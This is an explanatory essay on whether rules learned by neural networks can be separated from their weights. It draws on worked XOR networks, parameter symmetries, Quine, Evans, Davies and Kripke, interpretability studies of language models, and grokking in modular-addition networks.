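# Can a neural network's learned rules be separated from its weights?

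## What does it mean to say that a rule is "in the weights"?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called its weights. Programmers write the code that multiplies and adds, but an automatic process called training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right often enough. Such networks can produce grammatical English and add pairs of numbers that were not in their training data, so people say that they have learned the rules of English or the method of addition. Someone who opens a trained network's file sees only numbers, not rules of grammar or arithmetic, so people commonly say that the rules are "in the weights". They use this phrase in at least four senses. One is trivially true of every network, while others are hard to establish for any large network.

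### Weights, activations and training

The building block of a network is the unit. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, define it by what it does to its inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with one further constant, the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The simplest such function, and perhaps the commonest, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

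relu(z) = max(z, 0)

The ReLU function leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. Its output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A layer between the input and the output is called a hidden layer. The architecture consists of the number of layers and units, the connections between them and the choice of function.

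Researchers also call the weights "parameters", and both words here include the biases. Weights and activations are both numbers inside the network, but the weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the network computes new activations for each input.

A language model's training starts from random weights. Modern networks have millions, billions or trillions of them, according to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that the model gets a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and then a separate algorithm nudges the weights in a direction that makes the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. No person or program writes down a rule such as "the verb agrees with its subject" at any step. The procedure changes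 numbers, so the finished file holds numbers.

A researcher with the model's file can read every weight and record every activation for any input, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. But according to Quanta Magazine, these numbers do not amount to an explanation, and looking at them is of little use for predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

### Function, algorithm and implementation

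A rule can describe a system's function, its algorithm or its implementation, and much of the argument over networks comes from people not saying which they mean. The function is the system's mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever steps produce it. An algorithm is a series of steps and intermediate quantities that computes the function. The implementation is whatever carries out those steps.

The division goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels: computational, algorithmic and implementational. In sorting, the computational level is the task of putting a list in order. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the other two levels with bubble sort and merge sort, which are different algorithms for the task. Either can run as Python code on a laptop or be carried out by a person sorting index cards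 by hand. Marr used the example of a cash register, which Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) retell in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Shoppers expect the total not to depend on the order in which items are rung up. This is a fact about addition, so it should hold for any cash register, whatever its mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place a neural network's weights and the multiplications that use them at the level of implementation. They remark that we already know essentially everything there is to know formally about that level, but we don't know the algorithm.

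Marr's computational level describes the problem a system has to solve and the ideal solution to it. The function a network actually computes can fall short of that ideal. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a 2023 language model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. "Count the letters" is the rule of the task, but it does not accurately describe the function that GPT-4 computed.

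The border between algorithm and implementation is blurry too, and Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur it further. One cause of the blurriness applies to programs in general. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. One version repeatedly replaces a pair of numbers with the smaller number and the remainder on division. The other gets that remainder by repeated subtraction. Any program that carries out the subtraction version also carries out the remainder version, but the reverse isn't true, because a program may find the remainder some other way. A single program can therefore run two algorithms at once, one a coarser description of the other, so calling either one "the" algorithm requires choosing how finely to describe the steps.

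Several groups of researchers studied networks trained on the same arithmetic task and disagreed about what they had found. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels of abstraction. The solutions differed in their detailed circuitry but shared a more abstract procedure.

### Two networks for one truth table

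A network that computes exclusive-or is small enough to write out in full, and it makes these distinctions concrete. Exclusive-or takes two bits and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the kind then in use cannot compute it. Such a unit divides the plane of inputs with one straight line, and no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). A network with a hidden layer of two units can compute it.

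Network A is the solution that Jurafsky and Martin work through:

A(x1, x2) = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network B has the same architecture and different weights:

B(x1, x2) = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

Each network has nine parameters: four weights and two biases in the first layer, and two weights and a bias in the second. Given the input (1,1), both hidden units in A add the inputs to get 2. The first passes on 2, and the second subtracts 1 and passes on 1. The output is 2 − 2·1 = 0, which is correct. The full record for both networks follows.

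| Input (x1, x2) | A: relu(x1+x2) | A: relu(x1+x2−1) | A: output | B: relu(x1−x2) | B: relu(x2−x1) | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the inputs are bits, A and B have identical output columns, so they compute the same function, and the rule "the output is 1 when the inputs differ" is true of both. However, they compute it in different steps. A counts the ones and subtracts 2 if the count reaches two. B subtracts each input from the other and keeps whichever difference is positive. In A, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same pair of hidden activations, which Jurafsky and Martin single out as what makes the problem easy for the output unit. B produces different hidden activations for those two inputs, but the same ones for (0,0) and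 (1,1).

The architecture allows inputs other than bits. At (0.5, 0.5), A gives relu(1) − 2·relu(0) = 1 and B gives relu(0) + relu(0) = 0, the largest disagreement possible for inputs between 0 and 1. B's output is always the distance between x1 and x2, while A's output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then falls. The two networks agree along all four edges of the square whose corners are the bit inputs, but differ at every point inside it.

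So a researcher who tests only the four pairs of bits cannot tell A from B, but testing a fifth input distinguishes them. "Exclusive-or" fully describes both networks on those four inputs, but it doesn't specify what either does on any other input.

This result doesn't require specially chosen weights. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on exclusive-or from random starting points. They got six distinct solutions, which fell into two families that solve the task with different functions. For each solution, they also measured how similar the hidden activations were for each pair of inputs. These similarities were nearly uncorrelated between the two families.

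### Different weights, same function

Conversely, the weights can change while the function stays the same on every input, not only on bits. Two ways of doing this to A appear below. The second-layer bias is 0 throughout.

| Version of A | First-layer weights | First-layer biases | Second-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0 and −1 | 1 and −2 |
| Hidden units reordered | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | −1 and 0 | −2 and 1 |
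| First layer × 10, second ÷ 10 | (10, 10) and (10, 10) | 0 and −10 | 0.1 and −0.2 |

Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the output because the output unit adds up its inputs, and the order of addition doesn't matter. Rescaling works because relu(10z) = 10·relu(z), so the hidden activations become ten times larger and the second layer scales them back down. The biases must also be multiplied by ten. If the second bias stayed at −1, the input (0,1) would give 0.1·10 − 0.2·9 = −0.8 instead of 1.

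Any positive factor would work in place of 10, and each hidden unit can have its own. The −2 in A could be any negative number as long as the weights and bias coming into that unit compensate, even though it looks like the place where the network "takes off two". Rescaling preserves the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which the file doesn't store as a single number.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in the domain. They prove that, within a broad class of transformations, only reordering and positive rescaling, alone or combined, preserve the function at every setting of the weights. The class consists, roughly, of transformations so smooth that their behaviour near one point determines them everywhere.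 Each hidden unit has one free scale, so A's nine parameters give only seven degrees of freedom that affect the function, and at least two orderings of the hidden units produce each such function. For a layer of 100 units, the number of orderings has 158 digits.

Some networks may have further, "hidden" symmetries. But *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that weight settings without any occupy a nonzero volume of the space of all possible settings, though perhaps only a small part of it. It also cites an earlier proof that, under certain conditions, one can reconstruct a network's weights from its function alone, up to order and scale. This requires knowing the function's output for all real inputs, not just the four in a truth table.

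These symmetries show one weak sense in which a rule is distinct from the weights. The weights can change while the rule stays the same, so the rule is not identical to any one list of numbers. This gives no reason to think that the rule is a further ingredient inside the network.

Activations can be as misleading as weights. If we add a third hidden unit to A that computes relu(x1 − x2) and give it an outgoing weight of 0, A still computes the same function. But its hidden layer now contains one of B's intermediate quantities, and a researcher who looked only at activations could easily mistake it for a step in A's calculation. Theiss and colleagues show that adding, duplicating and rescaling units in this way can leave two networks with exactly the same function but almost unrelated hidden activations. This is one reason why researchers deliberately change activations and observe the output,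 and why stricter tests, such as causal abstraction, require the effects of those changes to match the effects of corresponding changes to a proposed algorithm.

### Four senses of "in the weights"

In *They're Made Out of Weights* (2026), a parody by Max Leiter, a speaker insists that a language model contains no dictionary and no grammar rules. The parody prompted the remark that there is no grammar separate from the weights. That remark is either a truism or a bold thesis, depending on what it means for a rule to be "in" the weights.

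In the weakest sense, saying that a rule is "in the weights" means that the weights determine the network's behaviour. Together with the architecture and the input, they fix every activation and, in a language model, the probability of every possible next word. The architecture matters because the same nine numbers as in A, without the ReLU, give 2, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs. In this sense the claim is trivially true, and it holds for every rule that fits the behaviour, including rules nobody would think of proposing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that one can always trace a computation multiplication by multiplication, and that such a trace explains very little.

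A stronger claim is that one can work the rule out from the weights. If a table of outputs counted as a rule, this would also be trivial for any finite set of inputs, because one could run the network on each and write down the results. A useful rule is a general statement shorter than the list of cases. For A and B, school algebra is enough to find one. With billions of weights, there is no guarantee that any short statement is true of the function, or that a person could follow the algorithm if someone wrote it down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They don't prove it, but they argue that without it, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation, is intractable.

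Another claim is that a separable part of the weights carries the rule. The toy networks can be separated into parts to some extent. When the inputs are bits, A's second hidden unit is active only for (1,1), so it computes "and". Without that unit, A is an adder, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2. Without its second hidden unit, B outputs 1 only for (1,0), which is "x1 and not x2". Each part computes a smaller rule, and computing exclusive-or takes all of them.

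For large networks the evidence is mixed. Researchers have pinpointed where a language model stores certain facts by copying activations from one run into another. But according to Quanta Magazine, they can sometimes change the model's knowledge of a concept by editing a different place from the one where the evidence located it. Some models contain many independent clusters of components that do the same job, and when researchers switch one part off, others may take over its function. Ku and colleagues likewise say that what language models learn is not obviously localized anywhere in the network. These findings count against the view that each rule is stored in one place, but they leave open whether the weights divide along lines less obvious than units and layers, so this sense is still disputed.

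The strongest claim is that the weights contain a statement of the rule. An ordinary program for exclusive-or contains a line such as "return 1 if x1 and x2 differ", which an interpreter reads and executes. A network would be similar if some of its weights encoded the rule in a notation and the rest of the network read and applied it. Neither A nor B works this way. Training isn't designed to produce such a statement, so anyone who claims that a large network contains one has to find it.

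Griffiths and colleagues describe a range of positions on large networks. A network might simply implement a traditional system of symbols and rules, or it might be so unlike one that we should stop talking about symbols, and the truth probably lies in between. Even a network that implements such a system need not contain a stated rule, just as a pocket calculator adds correctly without containing a sentence about addition. Griffiths and colleagues think that symbolic rules describe the problem a network has to solve, and that non-symbolic processes approximate the solution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closer to saying that networks contain real rules. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which are not stated in the file of weights but which researchers can extract, and that an extracted explanation is right only if it matches the network's steps as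 well as its outputs.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about algorithms. In the philosopher W. V. Quine's terms, a rule about the function need only fit the behaviour, whereas a rule carried by some part of the weights would have to guide the behaviour, meaning help to cause it. When a language model recites a rule of grammar on request, the recited sentence is an output like any other, and we would need separate evidence to tell whether it describes how the model forms its own sentences.

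### Weights and prompt

Some rules that a language model follows come partly from the prompt, the text that a user gives it. The prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights. Even so, a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Exclusive-or is a small example of this. We can treat x1 as an instruction and x2 as the data it applies to. Network A copies x2 to the output when x1 is 0 and flips x2 when x1 is 1. The weights are the same in both cases, and the input selects which rule applies. The weights give the network the ability to follow either rule and to respond to the instruction at all.

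In a language model, the contributions of the prompt and the weights are harder to separate. Griffiths and colleagues imagine learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must guess which other strings are. One learner offers "3,4 -> 5", taking the rule to be about the number line. Another offers "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example. Both guesses fit the example. If the example is put into a prompt, the weights, as shaped by training, make one continuation more likely than the other, so the rule the model follows depends on both the prompt and the weights.

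A prompt can also state a rule explicitly, for instance "form every plural by adding -oz", though the model may not follow it. The rule does not carry over to a new conversation without that sentence, because the prompt did not change the file of weights. Further training on texts full of -oz plurals could make the rule last. That training would change the numbers in the file, but the file would still contain no sentence about plurals.

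## When does a system follow a rule, and when does it only fit one?

Philosophers argued about unstated rules long before large language models existed, using ordinary English speakers as their test case. Most speakers produce grammatical sentences but can state very few rules of grammar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares them to a cyclist rounding a corner. A complicated set of equations correctly describes the cyclist's movements, but the cyclist can stay upright without knowing the equations. The rules of grammar may describe speakers in the same way, or speakers may have the rules in their heads in some further sense that needs explaining.

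### Two grammars for one language

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two grammars of English, one based heavily on the work of the Latin grammarians and the other a streamlined system by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. The two are extensionally equivalent, meaning that exactly the same infinite set of strings is well-formed under both. One school in Denmark teaches its boys English by the first grammar and another by Jespersen's, but the boys all end up sounding alike.

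Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys because both describe it correctly, but each guides only half of them, because a rule must cause behaviour to guide it. Both grammars also fit the speech of people who grew up with English. On Quine's account neither guides that speech, because a rule guides only people who know it and can state it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought there was something between consciously following a rule and only fitting it. In the 1960s he claimed that all speakers know the grammar of their language and are born knowing a universal grammar, a set of principles common to all human languages. This knowledge is tacit, meaning that speakers use it whenever they talk but can't state it or call it to mind. If Chomsky is right, a rule can guide people who can't state it, and one of two equivalent grammars can be right and the other wrong. Both grammars describe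 the same function, since they sort strings into sentences and non-sentences in the same way, so the dispute is about which algorithm speakers use.

Quine accepts that speakers must have some habit of building sentences from parts, since nobody learns an infinity of sentences one at a time. But he asks what evidence could show that the habit matches one grammar and not an equivalent one. Suppose one grammar divides "Mary saw John" into "Mary" and "saw John", and the other divides it into "Mary saw" and "John". Asking speakers whether the sentence is grammatical can't settle which grammar they use, because the two grammars agree on every sentence. Asking them which parts are the real ones doesn't help either, because the linguist still needs a test of what "real parts" means, and speakers can hardly provide one by answering a question the linguist doesn't yet understand.

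If children are born with principles that exclude some grammars, as universal grammar holds, no child could have learned an equivalent grammar that breaks them. But Quine distrusts the evidence for linguistic universals too. A linguist who reports that every known language has subjects and predicates has first translated those languages into English, and may have found only a by-product of the translation.

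Quine still allows that inquiry could convince him that speakers have one grammar implicitly in mind, once the criteria are clear. He suggests looking at people's dispositions to make or accept certain transformations and not others. A small piece of such evidence is that English speakers answer "Who saw John?" with "Mary did", where "did" stands in for "saw John", but have no comparable word for "Mary saw".

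### A hundred sentences

The British philosopher Gareth Evans described what fuller evidence would look like in a paper published posthumously in 1981. He used an invented language with ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, which gives 100 sentences. Sentences containing a are about John, and those containing b are about Harry. F means "is bald" and G means "is happy", so Fa means that John is bald.

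Two theories give the right meaning for all 100 sentences. One is a list with 100 entries. The other has 20 entries, one for each word, and a principle for combining them. A speaker who understands the whole language fits both theories. Evans thought such a speaker might have either 100 separate dispositions or 20 and a way of combining them. For a speaker with 20, tacitly knowing that a stands for John means having one state that is involved in understanding every a-sentence, whatever the predicate. The philosopher Crispin Wright (1986) points out that this implies the correct theory of meaning has to match the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that make up the dispositions.

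The two kinds of speaker agree about every sentence, but they should learn, forget and correct themselves differently.

| What happens | Speaker with 100 dispositions | Speaker with 20 and a way of combining them |
|---|---|---|
| A new name, k, turns up in the sentence Fk, and someone explains that sentence | Understands Fk and needs nine more lessons for Gk to Ok | Understands all ten k-sentences |
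| An injury destroys one disposition | Loses one sentence | Loses the ten sentences that share a word |
| Someone points out that Fa is about Jack, not John | Corrects one sentence | Corrects all ten a-sentences |

All of this shows up in behaviour, so Evans meets Quine's demand. But the evidence is only probable, because a speaker with 100 dispositions could lose all ten a-sentences at once if the brain happened to store them side by side. It would take several patterns pointing the same way to make such a coincidence hard to believe. The method also applies to the sentence ABC. A speaker who builds it from AB and C presumably uses the same state for AB in other sentences, so damage to that state should affect those sentences too.

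Researchers can damage part of a neural network, measure the result, undo the damage and try somewhere else, without having to wait for an injury as they would with people.

### One cause for many cases

Martin Davies, another British philosopher, made Evans's idea more precise and applied it to neural networks in 1990. Budding (2025) explains Davies's account in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* and then defends language models against his verdict.

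Several of a system's input-output pairs may share a pattern, as when every a-sentence gets an interpretation about John. Davies calls the system causally systematic relative to that pattern if a single mechanism inside it takes part in all of those cases and explains why they share the pattern. He calls this mechanism a causal common factor. A system that has memorised each pair separately may behave identically without being causally systematic.

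The condition is relative to a pattern, so a system can follow one rule and merely fit another. Even the small exclusive-or networks A and B can differ in which rules they follow, because A handles the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) through the same hidden unit, while B uses a different unit for each.

Davies sets two other conditions. The first, semantic description, requires the inputs and outputs to stand for something. The second, syntactic structure, requires inputs with similar meanings to share a physical property that makes the common factor respond to them. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical form of the input, not grammar.

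Davies thought that neural networks, then called connectionist networks, failed on syntactic structure. They represent an item as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with the context. The pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If these patterns share no property, nothing ensures that one mechanism will process them all. Awkwardly, this verdict puts a network that handles new sentences well in the same class as a look-up table, which can't handle any.

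### Do language models meet Davies's conditions?

Budding argues that language models can meet all three conditions if philosophers relax the one about syntactic structure, and that there is preliminary evidence that some models do.

Semantic description is the easiest condition to meet, because a language model's inputs and outputs are strings of words, and words conventionally refer to things. Davies never spelled out what the condition requires, so it is hard to argue that a language model fails it. But a printed phrase book would also meet it, so the condition does little to separate following a rule from fitting one.

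Budding loosens Davies's requirement for syntactic structure from an identical property to a similar one. A language model converts each word into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Inputs about the same thing therefore have similar embeddings, and she argues that this similarity is enough for them to go through the same processing.

It is not obvious how similar two embeddings must be to count as close enough. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous European monuments, so their embeddings are probably fairly similar, but the model has to connect one with Paris and the other with Berlin. Budding may also be conceding more than she needs to. In the usual design, the first layer is a table that gives a word the same numbers wherever it appears, apart from a code for its position in some models, and surrounding words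 affect those numbers only in later layers. The word "coffee" therefore starts out the same in both phrases, which is the shared property that Davies said was missing. Budding's weaker condition is still needed for wordings with no key word in common, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower on the Champ de Mars".

Causal systematicity is the main condition, and only experiments can test for it. Budding relies on a 2022 study of GPT-J, an early language model, by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They took a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", corrupted the model's activations until it no longer answered "Paris", and then restored them bit by bit until the model answered correctly again. The activations that mattered most were in the middle feed-forward layers, which process each word's numbers separately. The researchers then edited the weights of one such layer to make the model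 place the tower in Rome. The change carried over to most paraphrases of the prompt and left most unrelated facts unchanged. Budding takes this as a sign of a causal common factor, since editing one of many memorised pairs would have changed only one answer.

She is cautious about it because the edits sometimes failed to generalise or changed other facts, and because editing a different place can work about as well. This last problem seems more serious than she acknowledges. If an edit carries over to paraphrases, the paraphrases must reach the edited layer in a similar form, which is good evidence for her version of syntactic structure. But this doesn't show that the original answer, "Paris", came from that layer. The edit adds a new association, which could override an answer that the model had put together elsewhere, even from several separate places.

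It is also unclear how far this counts as a rule. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can be worded in many ways, but it is one fact. It corresponds to a single sentence in Evans's language, whereas his speaker was interesting because one word contributed to ten sentences.

An experiment closer to his would damage a predicate and test which sentences the system can no longer handle. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, did nearly that with two versions of Llama-2. They chose 12 relations, such as "the CEO of" and "the mother of", and looked for neurons whose output predicted well whether a prompt involved a given relation. For each relation they took the top 3,000, which is less than 0.4% of the feed-forward neurons in the smaller model. They then set the output of those neurons to zero and tested the models on 50 subjects that they had not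 used in the search.

For most relations, accuracy on the new subjects fell noticeably when researchers switched off the neurons they had found using other subjects. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference, so the drop was not just due to general damage. If the model stored every fact separately, switching off neurons found using some companies would not be expected to affect facts about others. This is evidence for something like a causal common factor for the relation.

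The losses also differed from those Evans's ideal speaker would suffer. With one exception, accuracy never fell to zero, and switching off more neurons made the models lose more facts. The relations also overlapped. "Mother of" and "father of" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and switching off the neurons for a star's constellation made the larger and the smaller model worse at naming the continent a landmark is on. Sometimes switching off one relation's neurons improved the answers about another.

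Liu and colleagues attribute the drop on new subjects to the relation alone, since the two sets of prompts share no subjects. But they built both sets from the same templates, so some of the neurons may respond to the wording instead. One piece of evidence against this is that some of the effects carried over to other languages, where the words are different.

Davies asked a yes-or-no question, but the answer is a matter of degree. On this evidence, language models are not look-up tables for facts, but they don't have one clean mechanism per relation either. Budding's claim holds if "tacit knowledge" can be partial, but not if a common factor has to serve all the cases that a rule covers, as Davies wanted.

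### Plus and quus

Even if researchers found a single mechanism behind every sum a network performs, they could still ask which rule the mechanism follows. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this question about people in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) surveys the debate that followed.

Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, called quus:

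x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum this person has ever done is correct on either reading. If they meant quus, they should now answer 5 to stay consistent. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but he wants to know which fact about the person makes it false. The sceptic lets them use perfect memory and complete knowledge of their own mind and behaviour. Saying that they had a general instruction in mind, such as "count out two heaps, push them together and count the result", does not answer the sceptic, because all their past counting was of small heaps too, and the sceptic can give "count" an equally strange meaning.

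Kripke's puzzle is about which of two different functions, plus or quus, is the standard for a right answer. Quine's problem is different because his two grammars agree on every case, so they describe one function and differ at most in the algorithm.

Quine requires that someone guided by a rule be able to state it. But to act on a stated rule, a person apparently has to infer what it requires in the case at hand, and inferring is itself a way of following a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Wright and Paul Boghossian have raised versions of this difficulty, and that Wright concludes that in the most basic cases nothing really guides us. Even the Danish schoolboys must at some point apply their grammar without consulting a further rule. If so, the fact that a network's weights contain no stated rule is a poor reason to deny that the network follows one.

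Unlike Kripke's adder, someone who has the weights can put in 68 and 57 and run the network instead of guessing the next answer from the previous ones. If the network accepts only inputs up to a certain length, they could in principle tabulate the whole function, and a sceptic would then have no grounds to doubt what the network will do.

Researchers who have a network's weights and can predict its every output may still be unable to say which outputs are mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 for 19 + 19. If a network did the same, one researcher might call it a poor adder and another might call it perfect at addition without carrying, even though both have the same weights and expect the same output for every input. Similarly, a network that gives 2 for 9 + 5 is right if it is working out the time on a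 twelve-hour clock and wrong if it is adding up a shopping bill, though its weights are the same in both cases.

### Dispositions, simplicity and practice

The most widely discussed reply to Kripke is that someone means plus if they are disposed to give the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three problems with it. First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, and a sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, people are disposed to make errors, and the reply turns those errors into correct answers to some other question. Third, the reply describes what someone will say, not what they should say to follow the rule.

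Simon Blackburn answered the first problem by pointing out that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although no glass will ever get there. In the same way, a person might be disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers. Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. A language model is like the person, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. How it would handle longer inputs depends on how someone enlarges it.

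Jared Warren tries to deal with errors by counting only what people stably say in normal conditions, such as when they are sober and rested. Critics object that no list of conditions can guarantee correct answers unless it already assumes that the person means plus. The difficulty is worse for networks, which don't get tired or drunk. If a network runs without randomness and drops the carry on a problem, it will do so every time it gets that problem, even on working hardware. Kripke considered and rejected the idea of a machine that embodies addition, because what counts as a breakdown depends on what the machine's designer meant it to do.

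Another reply appeals to simplicity. David Lewis held that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, while someone who quadds does not, so quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" and a less natural thing to mean. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would apply to both mathematical functions and physical properties. Another objection is that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis about their own past behaviour is simplest.

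That complaint doesn't apply to networks, because nobody needs to explain how a network knows its own rule, and the researcher studying it really is comparing hypotheses. The researcher can compare their simplicity by counting units. A single unit can add two numbers, but computing quus takes extra units to detect whether either number has reached 57. This is a fair reason to expect plus before examining the network. If the researcher then finds the extra units, the network computes quus, and the simplicity of addition doesn't make its answer of 5 a mistake.

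Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to give up the search for a fact about the individual. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains it, members of a community may say that a speaker means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with theirs in enough cases. If someone answers 5 to 68 + 57, the others correct that person and eventually stop treating them as someone who adds.

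In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) applies a view of this kind to language models. He argues that only people decide whether a model's output is correct and bear responsibility for relying on it, and that no fact about an isolated system gives it a place in that practice. He thinks greater capability would not change this, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a place.

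This reply suits the clock and the till, where people's purpose for the network does seem to decide what counts as an error. It is less satisfying as an answer to Kripke. A community has also done only finitely many sums, so a sceptic can ask what makes its practice adding rather than quadding. This may not matter much to someone studying a network, who can take the community's arithmetic for granted and ask how well the network matches it. The standard then comes from outside the network, but those who look for rules in weights need not accept Fenoglio's stronger claim that what is inside a system has no bearing on whether it is answerable to that standard. If two networks make the same error on a sum, one may have a carrying mechanism that misfired while the other has no such mechanism, and only the first network's error can reasonably be called a slip.

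### Kripke's puzzle as a challenge for evaluation

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (October 2026), Barman, Naim and Asher apply the puzzle to testing language models, treating a model's training data as its finite history of use. They argue that high scores on new examples, even ones that differ from the training data, don't show that the model has acquired the rule, because the new examples only make the finite history a little longer. They also point out that an ongoing practice of correction holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model is tested against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements.

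They propose testing whether a model can form a general function from a particular case and apply it to others, and whether it can keep applying a fixed procedure as the input grows. By their own argument, these tests can't settle whether the model follows a rule, because a test with 35-digit numbers is also finite, and there is a version of quus that differs from addition only from 36 digits on. The plus/quus problem also doesn't predict the collapse they observe when models add numbers longer than those in training, though they say it does, since Kripke's adder gets every answer right and the sceptic is still not satisfied. Their tests are better understood as ruling out some of the likelier ways for a model to fit a rule without following it.

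For the main experiment, Barman and colleagues paired 214 school mathematics problems with variants that had the same structure but different numbers. In one problem, a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply that formula to the variant, in which a laboratory has 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each. The right answer is $3,485.

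Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same when they solved the variants directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their own formulas. With much larger numbers, the scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Qwen3-32B had written 191 correct formulas. It got the right answer from 181 of them with the original numbers but from only 90 with the large ones, so in many cases it could state the rule but not carry it out with large numbers.

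The researchers acknowledge most of the limits of these results. They told the models which quantities to treat as variables, and the models may have seen the source problems in training. The ten models they tested included ones from 2024 and 2025 with at most 70 billion parameters, and their scores can't be used to judge the strongest models of late 2026. A wrong answer with huge numbers may also be a multiplication slip, which people who know the rule often make.

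Another experiment comes closer to Quine's schoolboys, because the prompt stated the rule. Barman and colleagues gave the models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit from the right, keeping track of the carry, and told them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 out of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. The other 66 answers fitted the rule, but the written steps did not follow it. Those steps are also only output, so they do not show how the network reached the 66 answers.

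## What do researchers find inside networks trained on a known rule?

A small network trained on arithmetic is easier to study than a language model. The researcher chooses the rule, generates every example from it and can list the trained network's output for every input. Since this shows which function the network computes, researchers mostly study the algorithm it uses. The usual task is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which the answer is the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by a fixed number p. When p is 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2.

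Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these and tested it on the rest. Today's language models are much larger networks of the same general type.

The numbers enter this network as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Each symbol has an embedding of 128 numbers, which start out random. An attention layer combines information about the two input symbols, and 512 hidden ReLU units process it. The output layer gives a score, called a logit, to each of the 113 possible answers, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

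### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that a network trained on a small task of this kind could memorise its training examples, do no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then reach perfect accuracy. They called this grokking. Nanda and colleagues' network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

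The delay depends on the training conditions. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. With enough training data, the networks improved on seen and unseen sums at the same time.

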